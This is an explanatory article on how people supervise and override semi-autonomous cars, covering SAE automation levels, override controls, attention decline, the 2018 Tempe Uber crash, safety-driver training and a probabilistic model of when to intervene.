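# Human supervision of semi-autonomous vehicles: when and how people override the automation

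## Who supervises an automated vehicle and what they can override

Many cars can now steer, accelerate and brake by themselves, provided a person watches and steps in when the automation errs. Typically the car begins a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and the person aboard has a few seconds to decide whether to stop it. That person is the supervisor, whichever seat they sit in. An override is an intervention the supervisor starts against what the automation is doing.

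Drivers do not always have a few seconds in which to intervene. In October 2025 the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, most of them involving cars that ran red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. In some of the lane changes, the driver seems to have had little warning or opportunity to intervene. The agency is therefore examining whether such unexpected moves can make the driver's supervision completely ineffective.

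Many people now supervise automated vehicles. Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders in December 2026 that FSD had 1.7 million paying customers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026). In China, systems that steer and control speed under constant supervision have reached 70.5 percent of passenger vehicles, according to a ministry figure in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

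### Which automation needs watching

The usual terms for driving automation come from J3016, a document by the engineering standards body SAE International. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for supervision.

At Level 2, partial automation, the car handles both steering and speed, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a PAVE handout that reproduces SAE's chart, states that you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system despite its name. Version 15 reached its first customers in November 2026, and the driver must still watch the road at all times (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026).

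At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does the whole driving task in set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. At Level 4, nobody has to take over inside the car's service area. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* summarizes this as "you ride". Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a rule of thumb that covers most cases: you are still driving if you are expected to pay attention.

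The levels specify who must watch the road, but little else. Safe Autonomy (2021), a blog on the safety of automated vehicles, points out that J3016 is a set of definitions and is not presented as a safety standard. A Level 2 system may not notice an object in the road, so its driver must stay vigilant at all times, but the definition does nothing to keep the driver vigilant. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes hazard warnings from the levels because a warning does not change the driver's role.

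Carmakers in Europe and the United States have been backing away from Level 3 automation in private cars. BMW's 6,000-euro Level 3 option let 7 Series drivers turn to other activities on motorways at up to 60 km/h. BMW dropped it from the model's 2026 facelift, citing limited benefit and a lack of demand, as heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports. Mercedes-Benz had already suspended its own Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, which was the only such system in American private cars, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mercedes is instead launching a Level 2 system for whole journeys, including dense city traffic. Under the German regulator's approval, described in *Mercedes-Benz becomes first carmaker to get regulatory approval* (2026), the driver must pay attention throughout. At both companies, automation is therefore spreading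 to more difficult roads while drivers must still supervise it constantly.

In China, by contrast, the industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models for sale in December 2025, both confined to designated roads, and Volkswagen has begun testing its own Level 3 system in Hefei, as UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* reports. From July 2027 a mandatory standard will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, according to Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*.

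Many robotaxis carry a human supervisor, even though they aim for Level 4 automation, which should not need one. In Munich, Uber and the Chinese developer Momenta run robotaxis under a test permit that requires a person in the cabin, so a trained employee watches from the driver's seat, as Fakti's *Free Autonomous Taxis in Germany* describes. Companies tend to withdraw these supervisors in stages. Motional, the Hyundai-backed robotaxi firm, put humans behind the wheel in Las Vegas in March 2026 and began removing them on 2 December. Riders can now reach support staff through the Uber app or the screen in the car, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*.

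Tesla operates robotaxis with different levels of human supervision. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reports that all of its California robotaxis have safety drivers because state regulators have required them. In Austin, when the first few cars went driverless in January 2026, the rest still had a monitor in the passenger seat. In Texas, Tesla has since registered 158 Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Rogelberg's *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a proposed Minneapolis ordinance that would put paid "safety monitors" in self-driving cars.

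| Role | Duty | Controls | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | Watch the road throughout and take over at any moment, with or without a warning | Steering wheel, pedals, a button or stalk that cancels the automation | Owner of a Tesla with FSD v15 |
| Level 3 driver | Stay available and take over on request | The same as at Level 2 | Driver of a Changan sedan, up to 50 km/h on set expressways in Chongqing |
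| Safety driver | Watch a test vehicle throughout and intervene when its automation errs | Steering wheel and pedals | Employee in an Uber and Momenta robotaxi in Munich |
| Safety monitor | Supervise a robotaxi from inside it | Limited when the monitor sits in the passenger seat | Tesla employee in Austin |
| Remote operator | Help the vehicle or its riders from elsewhere | Varies by service, from a voice link to instructions for the vehicle | Motional's support staff in Las Vegas |
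| Robotaxi rider | None | Screen, app or call to support, often no wheel or pedals | Passenger in a Zoox in Las Vegas |

Unlike other supervisors, a rider isn't expected to watch the road. *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a cabin with facing seats and no steering wheel or gas pedal. But a rider may be the only person able to notice that something is wrong.

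### What each control does to the automation

In SAE's table of roles, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reprints, the Level 2 driver decides when the automation should be on, and the system "disengages immediately upon driver request". But what counts as a request depends on the control and the car.

Braking is the least ambiguous way to override the automation. In most cars on sale, pressing the brake cancels the automatic speed control, and in many it also ends the steering assistance. A driver who brakes because the car is getting too close to a lorry may therefore have to take over the steering at the same moment.

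In many cars, turning the wheel firmly enough ends the automation, while a light turn does not. A sensor measures the torque, or turning force, that the driver's hands put on the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, has a hands-free mode for mapped highways. According to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, this mode accepts steering input and stays active as long as the car remains in its lane. The driver can thus nudge the car around a pothole and let go again. BlueCruise also has a hands-required mode, which uses torque as evidence that somebody is holding the wheel and shows a visual alert after 15 seconds without any.

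Pressing the accelerator usually adds speed and leaves the automation running. BlueCruise switches from hands-free to hands-required mode if the driver pushes the car past 80 mph. FSD v15 can slow down for speed cameras, and the driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator. After two cancellations at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there unless the driver deletes the entry, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026).

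In vehicles that have a stop button, pressing it commands the automation to halt or pull over, but the automation still does the steering and braking. The button is therefore more useful when the car is driving well but going to the wrong place than when the fault is in the steering or braking.

A Tesla update that began rolling out in November 2026 also lets some cars take control from the driver, by switching FSD on to avoid a collision. According to Tesla Mag's *« Pas suffisamment attentif »*, this can happen when the cabin camera detects that the driver is insufficiently attentive, or when the driver may have switched FSD off by accident. The second trigger suggests that a control input is an imperfect guide to what the driver wanted, since a torque sensor may not distinguish a bumped wheel from a deliberate override.

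### Overrides, takeover requests and disengagements

People often use "override", "takeover request" and "disengagement" interchangeably, which causes much confusion about safety figures. An override is an intervention that the human starts. A takeover request is a signal from the vehicle for the human to resume control. A disengagement is any switch from automated to manual driving, whether the human or the vehicle starts it.

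A driver can override the automation without disengaging it, for example by pressing the accelerator. The automation can also disengage without any action by the driver. BlueCruise needs visible lane markings on both sides to keep running, so worn paint can disengage it.

Takeover requests matter most at Level 3, where the driver may be reading when the request comes. The UN regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping systems allows a transition period of ten seconds after the request. A Level 2 driver has no such period and must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation* by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association. Sometimes the automation makes an error without signalling it, which engineers call a silent failure, and the human can correct it only by overriding the automation.

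If a driver grabs the wheel two seconds before an impact, the car is in manual mode when it crashes, even though the crash began under automation. To account for this, Tesla's safety report uses a rule that attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact.

### Trust, and two ways to get it wrong

In this field, trust means the supervisor's willingness to rely on the automation in a situation that carries risk. Overreliance means relying on it more than its abilities warrant. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the automation's reliability in a given situation. A well-calibrated driver might let the car drive without intervening on an empty motorway, but keep a foot over the brake near roadworks.

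People can't easily calibrate their trust in automation from experience, because good automation rarely errs in front of any one person. Understanding Robots describes its writer's five robotaxi rides in San Francisco as basically flawless, but argues that they prove very little, since human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. If a car makes dangerous errors at random, on average once in 10,000 miles, the chance of driving 1,000 miles without seeing one is e^(−1,000/10,000), or about 90 percent. For a car ten times as reliable, the chance is 99 percent. A driver who has seen no dangerous errors in 1,000 miles can therefore hardly tell which of these two cars they own.

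Reliability also changes with the situation, sometimes in ways a driver would not expect. Above 65 mph, the cruise control in the Ford cars that the NTSB examined does not slow for a detected stationary vehicle if the sensors have never detected that vehicle moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid false alarms from signs and bridges. The owner's manual warns that the system is no substitute for collision avoidance, but it does not mention this gap. A driver who has felt the car brake smoothly behind slowing traffic many times has good evidence that it will do so again, but no evidence that it will brake for a broken-down car in the middle lane.

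A supervisor can make two kinds of error. A missed override occurs when the human should have intervened but did so too late or not at all. For example, a driver sees a queue ahead, waits for the car to brake because it always has, and then brakes hard, far too close to the last vehicle. A needless override is an intervention in a situation that the automation would have handled safely. For example, the car approaches a red light a little faster than the driver would, and the driver brakes hard a moment before the car was going to.

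Missed overrides can cause crashes, which are then investigated. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The NTSB found that the Ford's driver had been distracted by the infotainment system and had relied too much on the automation. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. An official Chinese investigation reached a similar conclusion about a crash in Jiangxi in October 2025 that killed a family of three. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds when the car, in assisted mode, ran into a stalled semi-trailer. Needless overrides mostly go unrecorded, because once the driver has braked nobody can observe what the car would have done. Impressions of how often supervisors err therefore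 probably overrepresent missed overrides.

### The steps of the task

Supervising an automated vehicle involves four steps. First, the supervisor has to watch the road and the car's behaviour together. Second, they have to predict what the automation and other road users will do next. Even an attentive person can get this wrong. In a 2016 collision, a self-driving car's software predicted that a bus would let the car in, and the test driver expected the same. Third, the supervisor has to decide whether the predicted outcome is bad enough to step in. Finally, they have to act, using a control that they can reach and that works as they expect.

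The supervisor has to do all of this within the time budget, the time between the first sign that intervention is needed and the last moment when it can still work. Just before the San Antonio crash, the driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford swerved around the same stationary Honda, so a person watching the road could see and avoid the hazard, though only barely. At the Ford's speed of about 33 metres per second, a supervisor who needs two seconds to notice the obstacle and one more to be sure that the car will not brake travels about 100 metres before touching a control.

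## Keeping watch: why attention fades and what test programmes do about it

A supervisor can only correct an error they notice. When the automation is good, errors are rare, so the supervisor spends hours checking a car that is driving well. People are poor at this task, and they tend to get worse at it as the automation improves.

Attention can lapse in several ways. Vigilance decrement is the gradual decline in a person's ability to detect rare events during a long watch. In mind-wandering, the driver looks at the road but thinks about something else. Complacency means checking the automation less often than necessary, usually because it has seldom failed. The remedy depends on the cause. A rest break can help a tired driver, but it probably does little for one who has decided that the car doesn't need watching.

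### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

Psychologists described most of these difficulties decades before cars could steer themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where people watched automatic controls and stepped in when something went wrong. Drawing on vigilance experiments published in 1950, she concluded that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

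The half-hour figure does not transfer directly to driving, because there is far more to look at on a busy street than on a quiet control panel. But much of what a driver sees in traffic has no bearing on whether the automation is about to fail. Attention is also difficult to enforce. Some plants required operators to log readings by hand, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a driver can rest a hand on the wheel and look straight ahead while thinking about something else.

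The ironies of her title are results opposite to the ones people expected. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, and then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. In a car, the software drives the long, easy stretches of motorway and the human has to deal with the broken-down lorry in the middle lane. Similarly, a company installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly.

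Automation also erodes the skill and context an operator needs to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, yet operators usually step in when something unusual has happened and the task requires more skill than normal. They also lack context when they step in. Plant operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, while a driver who looks up from a screen may have a second or two.

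Automatic control can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A car's automated steering might correct for the pull of a soft tyre, so the driver suspects nothing until the correction is no longer enough. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and she recommended alarms for any rare event that an operator must notice quickly. That leaves open who will notice when the alarm itself stops working.

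*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes specialists' habit of responding to findings like these by treating variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that few of the usual safety measures would work without that variation. This fairly explains why test vehicles carry people at all, since a person can deal with a situation that nobody planned for. But a supervisor has to notice a situation before adapting to it, so the difficulty of keeping watch remains.

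### How better automation can leave the crash rate unchanged

Suppose a car's automation makes a dangerous error every 5,000 miles on average, and the person watching it misses 1 error in 100. If every missed error leads to a crash, the car crashes once every 500,000 miles. The developer then makes the software ten times as reliable, with one error every 50,000 miles. The supervisor now hardly ever sees an error, so they relax and miss 1 in 10, and the car still crashes once every 500,000 miles.

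These numbers are illustrative, not measured from any real car. They come from dividing the distance between errors by the share of errors that the human misses. Throughout the table, the software is the improved version and only the supervisor varies.

| Miles between automation errors | Errors the human misses | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 500,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 100 | 5,000,000 |
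| 50,000 | 1 in 20 | 1,000,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 10 | 500,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 5 | 250,000 |

The better software would make crashes ten times rarer if the supervisor stayed as alert as before, but it would double the crash rate if the supervisor came to miss one error in five. A developer therefore cannot tell from the software's error rate alone whether an update has made the supervised car safer.

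Attention may fall so far because drivers rarely see the automation make an error. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet an error about every five months in the first car and about every four years in the second. Nearly every time the driver of the second car checks the road, there is nothing to correct.

Research supports the direction of this effect, but not the particular numbers. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, reviews decades of work on people who monitor automation. Investigators and experimenters have found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less well when the system rarely fails, and they are less complacent when the task is simple. None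 of this establishes how many more errors a driver misses when a car becomes ten times as reliable, so the real figure could be anywhere in the table or outside it.

The example is also simpler than real driving. Many missed errors end harmlessly because another driver swerves or the lane happens to be empty. A software update may remove the easy errors first and leave the ones that people find hardest to spot, so people would miss a larger share of the remaining errors even if their attention stayed the same.

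### What happens to attention in Level 2 cars

Experiments on real roads suggest that partial automation weakens vigilance. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* (Biondi, Horrey and Donmez, 2023) summarizes one in which people drove a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac, both manually and with Level 2 automation. Vigilance fell further with the automation on than in manual driving. The drop also varied significantly from car to car, which the summary links to differences in their design, so carmakers can partly influence the loss of attention.

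Drivers' beliefs about the automation also matter. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested 96 ordinary drivers aged 24 to 54 in a modified Infiniti. The researchers could make its steering automation more or less capable and train each driver to expect more or less from it, so the training matched the car for only some drivers.

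The participants first drove on public roads and then moved to a closed track, where a safety driver sat in the back with a second steering wheel. On the track they completed 12 trials. In some they sent text messages, in some they watched a video, and in the rest they only supervised. Halfway through, they faced one of two surprise events. Either the steering automation failed and the car began to leave its lane, or a vehicle ahead moved away to reveal a slow one.

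On public roads, drivers whose training had led them to expect a lot were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whether or not the car was more capable. After the surprise, drivers in every group were more likely to have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and they paid less attention to the videos and text messages. Yet their stated trust in the automation did not change significantly. It was high at the start and rose over the session. Stated trust may therefore be a poor guide to how closely drivers watch.

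The experiment has several limits. Each participant took part for about four hours, so it cannot show how months of ownership affect attention, or how long the effect of a single surprise lasts. Every participant experienced a surprise, so there was no comparison group to show how behaviour would have changed without one. The researchers asked participants to text and watch videos, so the results do not show how often drivers would choose to do so. Training and capability made no measurable difference to how fast drivers responded to the surprise. Having hands on the wheel is at best a sign of readiness, and some drivers who watch the road still crash.

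Crash investigations show that inattention can contribute to crashes, but not how common it is. As in the San Antonio crash, the NTSB found that inattention and overreliance were among the causes of Level 2 crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. These drivers were members of the public. Paid professionals might do better, particularly if they are trained and know that a camera is filming them.

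### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. An employee sat at the controls to supervise it, and by then she had completed the 11.2-mile test route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

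The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and from a camera pointed at the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph in the right-hand lane | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
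| 4.2 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle, still stationary | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, stationary | Still looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
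| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but suppresses braking for one second | About to look up |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator has turned the wheel | Begins to steer left |

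The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. To predict an object's path, it combined the object's recent movements with a typical goal for that kind of object. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. So for more than four seconds it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along her own lane, while she walked steadily towards the car's lane.

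Once the software detected the danger, its design kept it from braking hard, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required more than a set amount of braking, the software held back for one second so that it could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert her at the start of that second. If it then calculated that even its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

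The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking might have helped, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems active, assuming perfect sensors and varying how the pedestrian walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

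That left the operator as the main safeguard. The car was moving on public roads for about half an hour, and she spent 34 percent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the console. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it recorded no input from her at that time. According to her phone records, her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

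An attentive operator would probably have had enough time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, with Herzberg in the next lane, clearly visible under the street lights. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped short of her by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. It estimated that the operator had two to four seconds overall to notice her and respond. The operator's last long glance away from the road lasted five seconds, during which the car travelled about 100 metres.

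The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. A vigilance decrement, in which attention fades over time, fits the evidence less well because the streaming began before the car reached a public road. Complacency is a plausible explanation after 73 laps of the same route, although phone records and video cannot prove why somebody stopped watching.

Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. When the operator started her training, each test car carried a driver who watched the road and a second person in the passenger seat who noted anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It argued that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person. The change also allowed it to run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other developers, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, kept two people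 in each car. The NTSB concluded that a second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her duties, and that even the simplified note-taking sometimes took the driver's eyes off the road.

Oversight was weak as well. Uber banned phones, and its cars had cameras that could have shown operators using them. But supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. With so few checks, the true number of offenders was probably higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the Tempe operator before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

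### Choosing, training and crewing safety drivers

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of companies that test automated vehicles, published guidance for safety drivers in the same month that the NTSB adopted its Tempe report. The guidance (AVSC, 2019) is voluntary and covers prototypes aiming for Levels 4 and 5. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), known as J3018, covers prototypes from Level 3 upwards that have a test driver on board. Its 2020 revision incorporated the consortium's guidance and changed J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice (SAE International, 2020). Neither document applies to owners of Level 2 cars, who do much the same watching and may have no training for it.

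The evidence for the recommended measures is uneven. Letting drivers experience failures has some experimental support, and the Tempe investigation provides reasonable grounds for checking drivers' attention and using a second crew member. The limits on working hours come largely from other kinds of transport.

**Selection.** AVSC's criteria start with at least three years of driving experience, no recent serious traffic offences, a drug test and a criminal record check. Interviews and questionnaires then screen for people who are interested in new technology but expect it to fail. This targets complacency more directly than a driving record does. The NTSB ruled out the operator's licence, driving experience and knowledge of the automation as factors in the Tempe crash, so stricter checks of that kind would probably not have prevented it. AVSC offers no data on whether an interview can predict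 who will still be watching after 70 uneventful laps.

**Training with injected faults.** Safety drivers begin in the classroom and practise manual driving, including emergency manoeuvres, on a closed course. They then supervise the automation in staged scenarios where the instructors know how it will behave. Next, the instructors introduce faults. They may run the automation in a degraded state or present it with a situation it cannot handle, so that the trainee has to take over. Trainees can do the riskier exercises in a simulator. They supervise the car on public roads only after passing written and practical tests, and experienced staff check their work there.

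The experiment by Russell and colleagues gives this approach some support, since a single surprise on a closed track made drivers watch the road more closely for the rest of the session. Fault training also lets safety drivers practise interventions that they seldom need in normal testing, so the consortium wants them to repeat it in refresher courses. This fits Bainbridge's view that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice at work.

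Training alone is not enough, however. Uber's programme already used motorized dummies on a closed course to teach operators to look out for jaywalkers. The Tempe operator had completed the programme and attended later refresher classes. She and her colleagues told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests, yet she was not looking when the pedestrian appeared.

For safety reasons, AVSC rules out injecting occasional faults during normal operation on public roads to keep drivers alert. Bainbridge also objected that operators will stop trusting automation if a company deliberately makes it fail more often. Random attention checks on a closed course avoid both problems. AVSC recommends them to teach drivers to notice when their minds have wandered, though a driver on a test course knows that something is likely to happen.

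**Briefings.** Before a trip, staff should tell the crew what has changed in the software, what it still cannot do and what the route will be like. Afterwards, the crew should report anything unexpected. Briefings take little effort and direct the crew's limited attention to where the automation is weakest. Staff can also learn from the crew what the software needs to handle. Uber's operators met jaywalkers all the time, but its software could not anticipate that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be crossing the road.

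The consortium suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of supervising the automation, with more rest on complex routes or when a driver has slept badly. It acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for safety drivers and points instead to American rules for other jobs, such as eight or nine hours of flying for pilots, ten hours of driving for people who carry passengers and twelve hours of work for train crews. People in those jobs are often doing something, while a safety driver mostly watches. Two hours is also four times the half-hour limit that Bainbridge gave for effective visual attention to a source where little happens.

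Before the crash, Uber's operators could drive for up to ten hours, with a compulsory break after at most four and a half. Uber then limited them to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. The new limits are probably a sensible precaution against tiredness, but they would not have changed much in Tempe. The operator had been driving for about 45 minutes when the crash happened, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was fatigued.

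AVSC recommends at least two people in the vehicle during early testing. One concentrates on safety and the other monitors the systems, takes notes and speaks up about hazards. Neither may use a personal phone or tablet while the automation is driving.

A second person watching the software can, in principle, help a great deal. The improved car in the earlier example errs every 50,000 miles, and its driver misses 1 error in 10. If a colleague catches half of those misses in time for the driver to act, the distance between crashes doubles from 500,000 miles to a million. That assumes the two people's lapses are unrelated, which is optimistic because both have watched the same reliable software for weeks and each may count on the other to pay attention. The NTSB based its case for a second person on its analysis of one crash rather than on a comparison of crews, so the size of the benefit is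 unknown.

The timing of the recommendation is also awkward, because the consortium ties two-person crews to early testing, when frequent errors give a driver good reason to stay alert. The consortium itself warns that safety drivers must stay vigilant for longer as errors become rarer. Companies therefore tend to remove the second person just as the driver's job gets harder. Rarer errors may justify the change, but only if the remaining driver stays attentive, which a company would need to check before sending drivers out alone.

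**Cabin cameras.** A camera can help catch a distracted driver if a person or a system acts on the footage. Uber had the footage in Tempe but seldom used it. After the crash, it installed a driver monitoring system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The system also sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. AVSC recommends either immediate warnings or regular reviews of recorded trips. It also asks companies to use proven monitoring equipment so that they aren't testing two immature systems at once.

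An immediate chime would address what went wrong in Tempe more directly than any of the other measures, because the operator repeatedly looked down for several seconds at a time in the minutes before the crash. It would do less about mind-wandering, when a driver's gaze may look normal. Uber's later record cannot show how much the cameras helped, because when the company resumed testing in December 2018 it also had two people in each car, better software and active emergency braking. By the time of the NTSB's report, it was also driving only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

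Outside auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures. In 2021 the certification body TÜV SÜD audited how the developer Argo AI selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers, according to a notice from AVSC. But a company may follow every procedure and still not know how many errors its drivers miss. Instructors could estimate this by injecting faults on a test course and counting how often each driver responds too late. The estimate would probably be too low, because drivers expect trouble on a test course more than they do after dozens of laps of a familiar road.

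## Deciding whether to intervene: trust, overconfidence and the cost of a wrong call

A driver can watch the road attentively, see a stationary car ahead and still do nothing because they expect the automation to brake. This error, called an expectation mismatch, occurs when a driver wrongly predicts that the automation or another road user will resolve a hazard the driver has seen. Reminders to pay attention do little to prevent it, since the driver is already paying attention.

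The decision is hard partly because, until it brakes, a car that is about to brake behaves exactly like one that has not detected the hazard. The driver has to guess which is the case, and a wrong guess means intervening either unnecessarily or too late.

### How sure a driver should be before leaving the car alone

Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle. Let p be the chance that the automation will not avoid it, and L the loss if the automation fails and the driver does not intervene. Let c be the loss from a needless override, including the delay, the jolt and the risk of being hit from behind.

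A driver who does nothing has an expected loss of pL. A driver who overrides pays c only if the automation would have coped, so their expected loss is (1 − p)c. Overriding is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

p > c / (c + L)

If a crash is 99 times as bad as a needless override (c = 1, L = 99), the threshold for stepping in is a 1 percent chance that the car will fail to cope. A driver who is 98 percent sure that the car will cope should still step in, because the remaining 2 percent is above that threshold.

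When p is 2 percent, 98 of every 100 overrides made by a driver who follows this rule will turn out to be needless, even though each was the right decision given what the driver knew. The number of needless overrides is therefore a poor measure of how well a driver supervises.

The driver also needs to estimate p, and one simple method is Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, a driver who starts with no idea how often the automation fails, and then sees it handle n conflicts in a row, puts the chance of failure in the next one at 1/(n + 2). After 500 conflicts the estimate is 1/502, or about 0.2 percent, which is below the threshold. This driver should therefore leave the car alone unless something suggests that the present conflict is going wrong.

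Bayes' theorem gives the strength of evidence needed to justify an override. When the driver notices a sign of trouble, the odds of failure are multiplied by the probability of seeing that sign before a failure, divided by the probability of seeing it before a success. The driver's initial odds that the automation will fail are 1 to 501, and the threshold for overriding is 1 to 99. The sign must therefore be at least about five times (501/99) as likely before a failure as before a success to justify an override.

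| Conflicts the driver has seen the car handle | Estimated chance that it fails in the next one | How much likelier a warning sign must be before a failure than before a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 52 | No sign needed |
| 98 | 1 in 100 | Exactly at the threshold |
| 200 | 1 in 202 | About 2 times |
| 500 | 1 in 502 | About 5 times |
| 5,000 | 1 in 5,002 | About 50 times |

Past success can lead a careful driver to discount a warning sign that should make another careful driver override. Suppose the car has not begun to slow where it usually does, which happens before 60 percent of failures but also in 20 percent of the conflicts that the car handles. The sign is therefore three times as likely before a failure. A driver who has seen 200 conflicts should override, but one who has seen 500 should wait, because the sign raises their estimated chance of failure only from 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

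A driver may have no sign of whether the automation will brake for an obstacle until the car passes the place where it would normally do so. Before then, the obstacle grows in the windscreen at the same rate whether or not the car has detected it. A driver who waits for evidence therefore has less time left to act on it.

The calculation assumes that an override always works. If it works only half the time, the threshold doubles to about 2 percent. The calculation also assumes that a needless override does little harm. With a lorry close behind, hard braking might be ten times as harmful, which would raise the threshold to about 9 percent. Finally, the calculation includes only two options, but the driver can also hold a foot over the brake, which has almost no downside and makes a later override quicker. This is a sensible way to treat a new car, which would never build up a record if the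 driver followed the first row of the table.

The most dangerous assumption is that past conflicts resemble the present one. If all 500 conflicts involved moving traffic, the driver has seen none with a stationary vehicle like the one in San Antonio, and Laplace's rule puts the chance of failure in such a conflict at 50 percent. The estimate can therefore range from 0.2 to 50 percent depending on which experiences the driver counts as relevant, and the rule does not determine which to count. Drivers make these decisions by feel rather than by calculating odds, but the rule is useful as a standard for judging them.

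### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

The best-known evidence for expectation mismatch comes from a Swedish test track, where Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*) had 106 drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car in three experiments. After the car had followed another vehicle uneventfully for half an hour, that vehicle swerved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The test car braked by itself in the first experiment but did not respond in the other two, in which 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object even though they were looking at it.

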